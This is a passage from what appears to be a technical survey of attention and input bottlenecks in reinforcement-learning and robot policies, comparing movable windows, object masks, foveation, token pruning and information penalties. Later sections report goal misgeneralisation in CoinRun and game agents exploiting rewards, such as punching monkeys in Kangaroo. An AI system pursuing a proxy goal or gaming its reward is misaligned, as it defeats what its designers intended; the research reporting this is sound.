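Q(o, a_motor, a_look) = Q_motor(o, a_motor) + Q_look(o, a_look)

In a game with 18 motor actions, the network needs 18 + 16 = 34 outputs, while scoring every combination would take 18 × 16 = 288. Shang and Ryoo tried a single policy over all combinations, but it failed to learn properly.

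A good look earns nothing by itself. It pays off only if a later motor action makes use of it, so the game's reward is a weak guide to where the window should go. Shang and Ryoo therefore add a second reward. A separate network receives two consecutive views and guesses which motor action the agent took between them:

r_look = −(1 − probability given to the action actually taken)

If the window shows the player's paddle moving left, the network might give "left" a probability of 0.9, which makes the penalty 0.1. If the window shows an empty corner, the probability might be 0.2 and the penalty 0.8. Training therefore pushes the agent towards views that show the effects of its actions. The total reward is the game's reward plus β · r_look, where β scales the penalty to the size of the game's rewards.

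The agent also has a short visual memory that stitches its last three views into one picture. If those views were 50-by-50-pixel windows in three different corners of the screen, the picture would cover 84% of the screen, although some of it would be out of date.

The table shows scores with the 50-pixel window after one million steps. A score of 1 matches the performance of DQN with the full screen and the same amount of training.

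| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.805 |
| Second reward not scaled to the game | 0.423 |
| No second reward | 0.421 |
| No second reward and no stitched memory | 0.231 |
| Window placed at random, with stitched memory | 0.367 |

Without scaling, the second reward made almost no difference. Shang and Ryoo set the scale using either the average reward of agents that had played with the full screen or the highest score possible in the game. The designer therefore needed information about unrestricted play to train the restricted agent well.

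Adding a blurred picture of the area outside the window raised the scores. The agent then slightly outscored full-screen DQN overall, and with the largest window it scored higher in 13 of the 26 games. But these agents had little training. After five million steps, full-screen DQN reached 4.106 on the same scale, and the agent with a window learned more slowly. The early lead is therefore weak evidence of which agent would do better with more training.

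In Battle Zone, the agent learned to keep the window mostly over the gunsight and the area where enemies appear. In Boxing and Freeway, it learned to move the window around the screen, roughly following the player or another important object.

Shang and Ryoo also gave simulated robots a movable camera. In a door-opening task, their best agent scored 291.0, against 240.6 for the best of four views they had chosen by hand. In a block-lifting task, an agent using a camera mounted on the robot's hand scored 233.9, and no agent with a movable camera scored above 107.2, so learning where to look can waste training when the designer already knows a good view.

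More recent work links an agent's gaze more closely to its task. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes EyeRobot, a robot system from the same year that learns eye movements through reinforcement learning. EyeRobot is rewarded when its eye movements help the manipulation policy trained alongside it, not for keeping its own movements in view.

The designer of such an agent has to know how much it must see at once to do the task, and whether its sensor can move freely. Shang and Ryoo assume the camera can move at every step and independently of the body, which is not true of a camera fixed to a robot's arm. The agent can't learn from an event that begins and ends outside its window. The second reward may not help either, since seeing a distant enemy usually gives the agent no information about its own last action.

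### Keeping only detected objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) fix the rule that selects what the agent sees. An object detector draws a box around each object, and their method, OCCAM, removes everything outside the boxes before the policy receives the frame. The amount of the frame that remains varies with the number and size of the objects.

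The team compared several kinds of mask. Object masks keep the original pixels inside each box. Binary masks paint the boxes white on a black background, so only position and size remain. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image. The team trained PPO agents with each kind of input on the ordinary games for 40 million frames, then tested them on altered versions without further training.

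| Game | Full frame | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Players recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 99 |
| Breakout, original | 290 | 324 | 360 | 380 |
| Paddle and ball redder | 52 | 171 | 349 | 374 |
| Riverraid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| New colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 7,995 |
| Amidar, original | 565 | 491 | 520 | 526 |
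| Enemies drawn as pigs | 555 | 352 | 531 | 108 |

Binary masks contain no colour, so recolouring an object can affect the policy only if it changes the detector's box. Object masks do contain colour, which probably explains why they protected the agents less in Boxing and Breakout. Agents given the planes did badly in Amidar when pigs replaced the usual enemies. The paper doesn't explain this, but the pigs may have ended up in a plane that had been mostly empty during training. A policy that receives object types depends on the designer's categories as well as on the boxes.

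Masks can also hide something the task needs without lowering the score in training. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river and has to stay between its banks. The masks remove the river, yet the masked agents matched the full-frame agent on the original game. Blüml and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. When they replaced the river with a straight one of constant width, the object-mask agent could not see the change, and its score fell from 7,939 to 2,904. The full-frame agent's score fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. A DQN agent with the full frame improved from 8,987 to 13,066, so the straight river is not harder in itself.

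A detector can also miss an object that the designer meant to keep. Blüml and colleagues warn about omitted objects but did not vary the detector's accuracy. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied it in Boxing and Pong by randomly replacing object descriptions with zeros. The agent, which had no other visual input, performed better when the detector missed fewer objects. It had experienced the same failure rate throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reliable detector suddenly gets worse.

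*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested a robot policy for sudden failures. A detector marks the target object with a box in each camera frame, and the rest of the frame stays visible. When the researchers removed 60% of the boxes after training, a basic version's score fell from 89.4% to 25.7%. The policy could still see the object but had learned to rely on the box. A version with first-frame anchoring, which reduces the policy's need for a new box in every frame, still scored 80.8%.

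*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) uses object masks to correct the decisions of a robot policy that already works without them. If the detector finds nothing, the robot acts as the original policy would. In a task of picking up a can, complete masks raised one policy's performance from 25 to 40. Removing 60% of the masked pixels lowered it to 27.

These results suggest that the harm from a missed object depends on whether the policy has learned to act without the detector. In OCCAM, the policy has no fallback within a single frame, because the mask removes a missed object along with the background. The policy receives the last four masked frames, so a brief miss may do little harm. But if the detector never finds a certain kind of object, the agent can learn about it only through its effects on other objects or on the reward.

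### Sharpening the image where a person would look

In imitation learning, the person who demonstrates a task can also show where to look. Chuang and colleagues trace this approach to a 2020 robot policy that predicted human gaze and cropped the image around it. Their system, GIAVA, keeps the surroundings but shows them in less detail.

An operator wearing a virtual reality headset controls two robot arms and a third arm that carries a camera, while the headset records where the operator looks. When the robot later acts without an operator, it has to predict the gaze point. The system centres the image on this point and cuts it into 20 patches, which are small in the middle and larger towards the edges. It then shrinks them all to one size, as the 2014 glimpse model did, so the outer patches lose detail. This is called foveation, after the fovea, the part of the human retina with the sharpest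 vision.

The designers fix the number and pattern of patches, and the system learns where to place them from recorded human gaze. Chuang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting gaze. In one, a separate network learns to predict the recorded gaze points from a reduced version of the whole image. In the other, the policy predicts its next gaze points together with the robot's movements.

They trained the policies on six simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, then tested them with and without unfamiliar objects scattered nearby. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks for policies with a pretrained image encoder.

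| View | Patches | Ordinary scene | With distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, equal patches | 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| Coarse, equal patches | 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| Foveated, separate gaze network | 20 | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| Foveated, gaze predicted by the policy | 20 | 62.7% | 50.2% |

The coarse view is a useful control because it has the same capacity as the foveated views. The policy with a separate gaze network beat it by 7.5 points in ordinary scenes and 14.5 points with distractors, which suggests that placing the detail around the predicted gaze helped. The foveated encoder also needed 94% less computation than the fine one.

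Chuang and colleagues conclude that foveation makes policies more robust to distractors, but their averages only partly support this. Adding distractors lowered the success rate by 24.2 points with the fine view and by 23.3 points with the foveated view and a separate gaze network, so most of the foveated policy's lead was already present without distractors. When the foveated policy predicted its own gaze, its success rate fell by only 12.5 points, but from a lower starting rate.

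A likely reason is the weakness Horsch and colleagues pointed out in input masks, since the gaze network also reads the whole scene. Chuang and colleagues observed that distractors could pull the network's predictions off target, particularly in the test tube pouring task. Success on that task fell from 92% to 30%, slightly below the fine view's 32%.

Blurring also caused failures without distractors. In one task, the robot has to shift its gaze from a package to a small hook near the edge of the view. The large outer patches show little of the hook, which leaves the agent with little information about where to look next. The policy that predicted its own gaze often failed to settle on the hook and succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 68% for the fine view.

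The results on a physical robot were less favourable. The team compared the fine view with the foveated view that used a separate gaze network, in 50 attempts per condition. The robot dropped a ball through a hoop in 64% of attempts with the fine view and 62% with the foveated one. With distractors, the rates were 48% and 56%. The fine view did slightly better at inserting a toothbrush into a hole, both with and without distractors. With so few attempts, chance could explain all of these differences.

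With gaze guidance, the designer does not have to list which objects matter, but the method assumes that the demonstrator looks at whatever the robot needs to see in detail. People also respond to things they do not look at directly. An operator might avoid a cup at the edge of the view without glancing at it, so the recorded gaze would not teach the robot to look there. The robot would then have to avoid the cup using only the blurred outer patches, even if the camera had captured it sharply.

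## Learned and imposed limits compared

When an agent does badly, training can change a learned bottleneck but not an imposed one. If a designer's mask hides the river in Riverraid, the river stays hidden however often the agent crashes. A trained selector that misses the river can learn to select it if the reward or the demonstrations push it that way.

Most systems mix learned and imposed limits, so the grid below treats capacity and selection separately. Capacity either has a fixed limit or is penalized in the training loss. CoRP is the robot policy from *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*.

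| | Selection fixed by the designer | Selection set by training |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity fixed | Observational dropout; *Mind the GAP*; pruning tokens by an attention rule | 2014 glimpse model; 2020 patch-selecting agent; proto-object agent; 2019 Atari agent; agent with a movable window; Attentional Bottleneck; gaze-guided robot; the token selectors of Du and colleagues and *APS-VLA*; CoRP |
| Capacity priced | None | Lu and colleagues' maze agent; InfoBot; Igl and colleagues' agent; InfoGating |

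Ten of the fourteen systems with trained selection have a fixed capacity, so a "learned bottleneck" usually learns which information to pass within a limit set by a person.

A rule that keeps the tokens with the most attention counts as fixed selection here, because the network that produces the attention weights was trained, but not to select tokens. The empty cell could hold an agent that is penalized for each real frame it receives and learns how often to receive one, while chance determines which frames it gets.

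A few designs fit none of the cells. OCCAM's detector passes on however many objects are on the screen. Horsch and colleagues penalise their policy when the share of open paths is above or below a 5% target, which is closer to a fixed limit than to a penalty on each open path. LightVLA, the robot policy by Jiang and colleagues, comes closest to letting training set both capacity and selection, since it has neither a fixed K nor a penalty for keeping tokens. It kept 78 of 512 tokens on average, ranging from 64 in one group of tasks to 90 in another.

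### A robot policy with 48 tokens per camera

The October 2026 study of CoRP compares a fixed capacity limit with a penalty on capacity use in the same policy. CoRP is small for a robot policy, with 48.9 million parameters. A pretrained image encoder turns each camera view into 256 patch tokens, and a resampler reduces these to 48. A generator with a single transformer block then produces the next 12 movements from the visual tokens, the instruction and the robot's joint state.

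The resampler starts with 48 learned queries for each camera. A small language encoder summarises the instruction as a vector u, which rescales and shifts every query before it looks at the image:

Q̃ = Q · (1 + γ(u)) + η(u)

Here γ and η are learned functions, and the multiplication is elementwise. Each adjusted query attends to all 256 patch tokens and returns one weighted sum of them.

Suppose a query is (1, 1), a patch showing a bowl has the key (1, 0), and a patch showing a drawer has the key (0, 1). The query matches both equally, so each patch gets a weight of 0.5. If the instruction to open the drawer gives γ = (−0.9, 0.5) and η = (0, 0), the query becomes (0.1, 1.5) and the drawer's weight rises to 0.73.

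Because this is soft attention, the only restriction is the number of blends, and it is fairly mild. The encoder produces 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers per view and the resampler passes on 48 × 768 = 36,864, a reduction by a factor of 2.7, compared with 135 for the 2019 Atari agent.

### A token budget against an information penalty

The study trained four versions of CoRP. Two use the resampler and two pass all 256 tokens per view to the generator. One version in each pair also has a variational penalty on every visual token, with β = 4 × 10⁻⁸. All four learned the 40 tasks of LIBERO, which come in four suites of ten. Each version made 50 attempts at every task.

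| Suite | All tokens | All tokens + penalty | 48 tokens | 48 tokens + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 89.6% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Goal | 55.8% | 33.6% | 95.8% | 33.0% |
| Long | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| Average | 83.2% | 77.8% | 97.0% | 75.9% |

Almost three-quarters of the improvement from 83.2% to 97.0% comes from the Goal suite. Its ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the robot's task. Without an instruction, CoRP succeeded 9.2% of the time there, about what it would get by picking a task at random. In the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, the choice of bottleneck made almost no difference.

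To test whether the visual tokens depended on the instruction, the researchers kept the camera images fixed, swapped in another task's instruction, and measured how much the tokens changed relative to their size. They changed by 49.7% with the resampler and by 5.4% when all tokens passed through. The resampler had evidently learned to extract different visual information for different instructions. When the researchers added the penalty to the resampler, the change fell to 13.6%.

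The study's explanation is that the penalty compares every token with the same standard normal distribution, whatever the instruction. For example, a token might hold the position of a drawer handle when the instruction is to open the drawer, and the position of a bowl when the instruction is to move the bowl. Keeping these two codes separate raises the penalty, so a vague code that stays the same under every instruction gets a lower penalty. Reducing the error in the predicted movements should favor separate codes, but probably only weakly, because the exact position of a handle affects just a small part of most movements.

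A penalty doesn't necessarily have this effect. The instruction adjusts the queries before the penalty applies, so the network could have learned to take in information about the handle only when the handle mattered, but the swap test suggests that it did not.

The training losses fit this explanation less well. The version with 48 tokens and no penalty performed best but had the highest training loss of the four. If the penalty had only deleted detail that the policy needed, the penalised version should have fitted the demonstrations worse. It may have fitted them better by relying on cues that did not carry over to new attempts. The researchers held back no demonstrations from training, so they could not check for this kind of overfitting.

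They also tested whether the task could be identified from the tokens. With all tokens and the penalty, a small classifier named the correct Goal task 99.9% of the time, although the robot succeeded in only 33.6% of attempts. The researchers conclude that the policy had the information about which task to do but lacked the visual detail to do it. But the classifier reads the visual tokens after the generator's transformer block, where they could already have absorbed the instruction from the language tokens. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what passed through the visual bottleneck.

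CoRP's success depends on its encoder as well as its budget, because the resampler can select only detail that the encoder has preserved. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a pretrained ResNet-34, which gives the same resampler 49 tokens per view, average success was 74.5%, and success in the Goal suite was 37.0%. Freezing the original encoder during training lowered the average from 97.0% to 77.2%.

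The version with all tokens also differs from the resampler version in more than capacity, because it has no queries and so the instruction rescales the patch tokens directly. Testing a version with 48 tokens chosen without the instruction would have shown how much of the gain comes from using fewer tokens and how much from the instruction's guidance.

The study used one training seed, one token budget and one value of β. Testing a single β can't show that penalties generally work worse than budgets, since a lower value might have done no harm. The test attempts also closely resemble the demonstrations, whereas in earlier experiments information penalties helped mainly in unfamiliar settings. All these comparisons were run in simulation on a closed set of tasks. CoRP also worked on physical robots, succeeding in all 12 attempts to place a cup on a plate, but those trials did not vary the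 bottleneck.

### Trained selectors and fixed rules at the same budget

Many methods for pruning tokens in vision-language-action policies apply a fixed rule to a trained policy, while others train a selector to choose which tokens to keep.

Du and colleagues' trained selector beat the attention rule by 5.9 points on the frozen policy OpenVLA-OFT with 32 tokens per view, even when the rule kept the tokens' original positions. With 64 tokens, the lead was 1.5 points (97.0% against 95.5%). In the Long suite, whose tasks have several stages, the lead was 19.1 points with 32 tokens and 4.0 with 64.

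*ActPrune* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven training-free methods on the same policy. The paper's own rule uses the robot's previous movements. In the fixed camera's view, it keeps patches along the gripper's path. In the wrist camera's view, it drops patches that look unchanged after correcting for the camera's motion. The table lists these results alongside those of two trained selectors.

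| Visual tokens kept | Seven methods without training | *APS-VLA* | VLA-ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.5% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 84.8% to 96.9% | 96.6% | not tested |
| 25% | 82.9% to 96.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| 12.5% | 80.6% to 88.6% | 93.9% | 95.4% |

The columns come from different papers with slightly different baselines, so small gaps mean little. But they follow the same pattern as the direct comparison, with a good rule doing about as well as a trained selector when half or a quarter of the tokens remain, and clearly worse when only an eighth do. One possible reason is that a token can look unimportant in a network's early layers and become useful once later layers have combined the image with the instruction, as *When and What to Prune?* (2026) warns.

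A trained selector also depends on the quality of its training signal. The selector in *APS-VLA* is trained to help predict a later camera view. With 128 tokens across both cameras, success in the Long suite fell from 94.3% to 89.3% when the target views came from other episodes of the same task. The attention rule scored about the same, 90.2%, in VLA-ACL's tests with the same number of tokens.

Random selection is an important control because neighbouring patches often contain much of the same information. Du and colleagues cite *SpecPrune-VLA* (2025) as finding that robot policies tolerate random pruning at moderate rates, but they did not compare their selector with a random selection of the same size. The four-way test of CoRP also lacked this comparison.

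Jiang and colleagues came closer by randomly altering LightVLA's token selection. Average success fell from 97.4% to 96.8% when they doubled the number of tokens by adding random ones, and to 96.6% when they dropped a random tenth of the selected tokens. They take this as proof that LightVLA keeps only useful tokens and drops only useless ones. But with 2,000 attempts per version, both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

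### Does a smaller budget improve the policy?

CoRP's gain of almost 14 points is far larger than those in other studies. VLA-ACL's selector with 64 tokens per view scored 0.2 points above its unpruned policy, and *APS-VLA* scored slightly below its own. Jiang and colleagues report that LightVLA scored 2.6 points above its unpruned policy, which scored 94.8%, but other papers report 96.5% to 97.1% for the same unpruned policy. Against those baselines, LightVLA's lead would be 0.3 to 0.9 points.

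Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *See What Matters*, trained a policy together with a module that reads image features at only a few points. The module averages the whole feature map into one vector and predicts the points from it. If a point falls between patches, the module blends the four nearest tokens, giving closer ones more weight. The blend changes smoothly as the point moves, so backpropagation can train the locations.

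With 16 tokens instead of 256, the robot policy π0 scored 96.0% on LIBERO, up from 94.4%, and with only four tokens it scored 95.5%. Two fixed rules that kept 100 tokens scored 92.9% and 89.8%. The new module had an advantage in this comparison because the policy trained with it, while the rules acted on a policy that had learned from the full view. Still, the results show that a policy can work with very few tokens if it learns with that limit. As in the other robot policies, each token can carry information from elsewhere in the image.

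In these studies, a few well-chosen tokens can be enough for the tasks in LIBERO, but the results differ on whether the restriction itself improves a policy. The size of the network after the bottleneck may explain some of the difference. CoRP's generator has one transformer block to relate 256 tokens per view to the instruction, while OpenVLA-OFT has 32 layers and can do much of the selection inside the network. Giving CoRP a deeper generator and all its tokens would test this explanation. A three-block generator raised average success to 98.4%, but the CoRP paper reports that result only with the resampler in place.

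The other pruning studies provide little evidence on how a fixed limit on capacity compares with a penalty on its use. Du and colleagues chose a fixed budget over a penalty on the number of tokens because a budget sets the pruning rate directly and needs no extra weight to tune. They did not test the penalty.

### How each kind of limit fails

A fixed limit that is too tight removes information the task needs, and performance can fall suddenly. Moon and colleagues found that their method lost only 0.4 points on OpenVLA-OFT with a quarter of the tokens, but 7.9 with an eighth. On another policy, π0.5, it lost 4.8 and 22.6 points at the same two limits. A limit that suits one policy may therefore be much too tight for another. Cutting from a quarter of the tokens to an eighth reduced OpenVLA-OFT's delay only from 53.6 to 52.0 milliseconds.

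As the limit tightens, success tends to fall first on long tasks. *SVD-Prune* (2026) selects tokens with a rule that requires no training. Reducing its budget from 256 to 56 tokens lowered success on LIBERO's long tasks from 55.8% to 47.0%, while success on the Object tasks stayed within 1.4 points of the unpruned policy. A long task requires different information at different stages, and missing one detail at any stage can make the whole attempt fail.

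When a designer instead penalizes the information that passes, a badly chosen penalty weight β is hard to notice because its value does not show how much will get through. A budget of 48 tokens is easy to interpret, but a β of 4 × 10⁻⁸ looks negligible and still coincided with a drop in success from 95.8% to 33.0% in CoRP's Goal suite. Success in the Object suite fell by only 0.2 points, so a designer who tuned β on those tasks would have missed the problem. Testing whether a classifier could identify the task from the tokens could also have misled the designer. In the version with all tokens, the penalty raised the classifier's accuracy on Goal tasks from 91.4% to 99.9%, while the robot's success rate fell from 55.8% to 33.6%.

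A trained selector can collapse early in training, when its choices are still close to arbitrary and the rest of the policy adapts to them. This may have happened to the 2020 patch-selecting agent in noisy scenery, where changing K did not fix the problem.

Random variation can keep other choices open for longer. Jiang and colleagues tested the fading noise in LightVLA's token scores. LightVLA kept 78 tokens with the fading noise. Without noise, it kept 72 and its success rate was 0.4 points lower. With constant noise, it kept 112 and had the same success rate as without noise. These differences are too small to show that the noise prevented a collapse. LightVLA also starts from a policy that can already do the tasks, so its early choices are probably better than those of an agent trained from scratch.

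A similar loop can form after training, while the robot is working. Some pruning methods choose which tokens to keep in the next step based on attention in the current step, which is already pruned. A dropped token receives no attention there, so the method may keep dropping it even after it becomes important. *The Gate, Not the Cache* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect on LIBERO's Object tasks by dropping 90% of the tokens from one camera and changing only where the selection came from. The robot succeeded in 31% of attempts when the selection came from the pruned steps, and in 98% when it came from separate passes over all the tokens.

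The failure was hard to detect because each action stayed close to what the full policy would have done. Luo and colleagues tried several warning signals based on the robot's actions, but none was reliable. They therefore run a full pass at every step. This adds no delay because the pass runs during the roughly 400 milliseconds the robot takes to carry out its current movements.

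## When the restriction keeps the wrong cue

The usual argument for restricting what an agent sees is that irrelevant detail can't mislead a policy that never receives it. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a formula by splitting the observation into two parts:

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here s is the true state of the game. The features f(s), such as the player and the monsters, mean the same in every level, while the features g_θ(s), such as the background texture, change with the level θ. The function h combines them into one picture. If levels differ only in g_θ, a policy that ignores g_θ earns the same reward in every level, including new ones, so a bottleneck that removed g_θ and kept f would generalise perfectly.

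A bottleneck trained on reward keeps whatever cues led to reward in training, and a spurious cue can lead to almost as much reward as the true one. For instance, the 2020 patch-selecting agent followed a painted false lane because patches of that lane looked like road edge. If the spurious cue also takes less information to represent than the true one, a limit on information favours it.

### Two cues and a price

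Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, each of which is right half the time. It earns 1 point for a right action and pays a price c for every image patch it reveals. The true cue needs three patches and is always right. The spurious cue needs one patch and is right 95% of the time in training. The agent does better with the true cue only if

1 − 3c > 0.95 − c, which means c < 0.025

| Price per patch | Score with true cue | Score with spurious cue | Score with no patches | Best choice |
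|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 | True cue |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Spurious cue |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Spurious cue |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | No patches |

Suppose the correlation falls to chance after training. The agent that learned the true cue is still always right, but the other agent is right only half the time, so the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points in training to 50.

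A fixed budget can do the same harm. If it allows only one or two patches, the true cue cannot get through, however long the agent trains. By contrast, in Igl and colleagues' classification experiment, the misleading signal was larger than the true one, so the penalty discouraged its use.

The position of the limit also matters. An encoder that reads the whole image can reduce three patches to a single yes or no. If the limit comes after the encoder, each cue uses one bit, so the penalty lowers both scores equally. The true cue still scores 0.05 higher, as it would without a bottleneck.

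### Causal confusion

Removing an input can help in imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings of the driver can match them closely by braking whenever the light is on. But when the policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the policy has to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

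The team reproduced this in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation, which in the Atari games meant showing it as a small number on the screen. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

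de Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in driving experiments by another group, which trained policies with and without the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity on unseen demonstrations | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
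| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A designer who chose between these policies by their fit to the demonstrations would have chosen the worse driver. A bottleneck trained on that fit would also favor the worse driver, since past positions improve the fit. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the policy learns to repeat the demonstrator's last action, which the history reveals.

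Removing inputs helps only if they are the right ones. To find them, de Haan and colleagues trained one policy with many random masks:

π_G(X) = f( X ⊙ G, G )

X is a list of numbers describing the observation, and G is a mask with a 1 for each number the policy may use and a 0 for each one it may not. ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In Pong, the observation was encoded as 30 numbers, which allows about a billion masks. The team let the policy play with different masks and used the total rewards to estimate how much each number helped.

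In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policies matched ones that had never received the misleading number. The mask for Pong removed this number and kept the ball and the paddles, while a random mask that removed equally many parts of the code lost important parts of the game. The difference therefore came from which parts each mask removed. The information needed to choose those parts well came from trying the masks in the game, because the demonstrations alone favoured the misleading cue.

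A mask also works only if the representation stores the cue separately from other information. In MountainCar, where a weak car must climb a hill, the team mixed the three observed numbers so that each contained some of the previous action. The mixing lowered the score from −137 to −145 when the team chose the mask by search, and from −140 to −165 when it chose the mask by asking an expert for the right actions. For the same reason, dropping image tokens may fail to remove a cue.

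In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the mask by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks anything that influenced the expert. It can leave some spurious features unmasked.

### Learning from the scoreboard

Reinforcement learning agents can pick up misleading cues too, even though they act for themselves during training. Song and colleagues trained an agent on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding it for moving right, and tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted a misleading cue, the timer in the corner of the screen, which had gone up as the agent progressed through the training levels.

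The team then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. A bottleneck that penalized each revealed pixel could therefore have hidden everything except the scoreboard without lowering the training reward.

Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on the test levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40. This supports restricting what an agent sees, but the researchers had to know what to hide. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards, and the black rectangle did not cover them.

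Song and colleagues also studied a simpler control problem in which the best action is a weighted sum of the observed numbers. One hundred of these numbers described the state in the same way in every level, and another 1,000 described it in a way that changed between levels. With only one training level, a policy could use either group, or a mixture, and perform equally well in training. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of changing inputs. Adding layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though the policy still received every input and the added layers did not let it represent anything new. This kind of overfitting can therefore be reduced without restricting the input.

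### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

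The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its intended goal did not. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

These agents had no attention bottleneck, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped, but the two-cue example suggests it would not. Running right works in every training level without any information about the coin, so even a tiny penalty on information favours ignoring the coin. Igl and colleagues found that their bottleneck improved performance in CoinRun, but that doesn't answer this question, because in the ordinary game the coin is always at the far right and an agent that only runs right can do well on new levels too.

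Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure with other cues. In one maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved. In another, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing", so whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on what the designer meant. An attention map centred on the yellow line in training would not have shown whether the agent was responding to its shape or its colour.

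### A bottleneck that people can edit

If training cannot identify the spurious cue, a person may be able to, provided that the bottleneck passes something people can read. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for this purpose. They process a frame in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
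2. Functions written by the designers calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these properties and relations, and the team then converts it into a decision tree.

The designers choose the available concepts, and training determines which ones the agent uses. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right when the player's horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Delfosse and colleagues report that the agents did at least as well on nine Atari games as ordinary convolutional agents trained for the same 20 million frames.

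In Pong, the tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. When a random agent played, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

To test this explanation, the team made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which had made their play look sensible.

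The team corrected this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game, agents without human guidance scored 17.2 ± 1.9 and agents with it scored 17.5 ± 1.8, so no one could have found the problem from the score alone.

The concept bottleneck let people find and remove the shortcut but did not prevent it, since the first agent had the same kind of bottleneck and still learned the shortcut. The search by de Haan and colleagues had kept both paddles in Pong, and rewards from the ordinary game did little to favor dropping the opponent's.

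Removing a concept can't fix a bad reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so the agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the agent then completed the level. Such corrections can also go wrong. In Skiing, the agent given a reward based on the distance to the next two flags stopped between them until the team added a reward for speed.

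The approach also depends on having a good list of objects. The main experiments read the objects from the game's memory, a nearly error-free method. With 5% of objects missing and small errors in position, neural versions of the agents learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the memory reader with components that learn to find objects without labels. A list of objects still leaves out things like the walls of a maze.

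Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran a larger test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They changed 15 Atari games in ways that mostly made them easier, for example by stopping all the cars in Freeway. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of the 15. Most ordinary agents did much worse on most of the changed games. Agents given lists of objects coped with new colours but often failed when the gameplay changed. The decision-tree SCoBots did better than most, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 games.

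The researchers conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. This conclusion is well supported in Pong, where the tree revealed the cue and hiding the opponent confirmed it. In the other games, an agent may also fail simply because it has never encountered stationary cars. A drop in score on an easier game shows that the policy is brittle, but not which cue is responsible.

### What varied training adds

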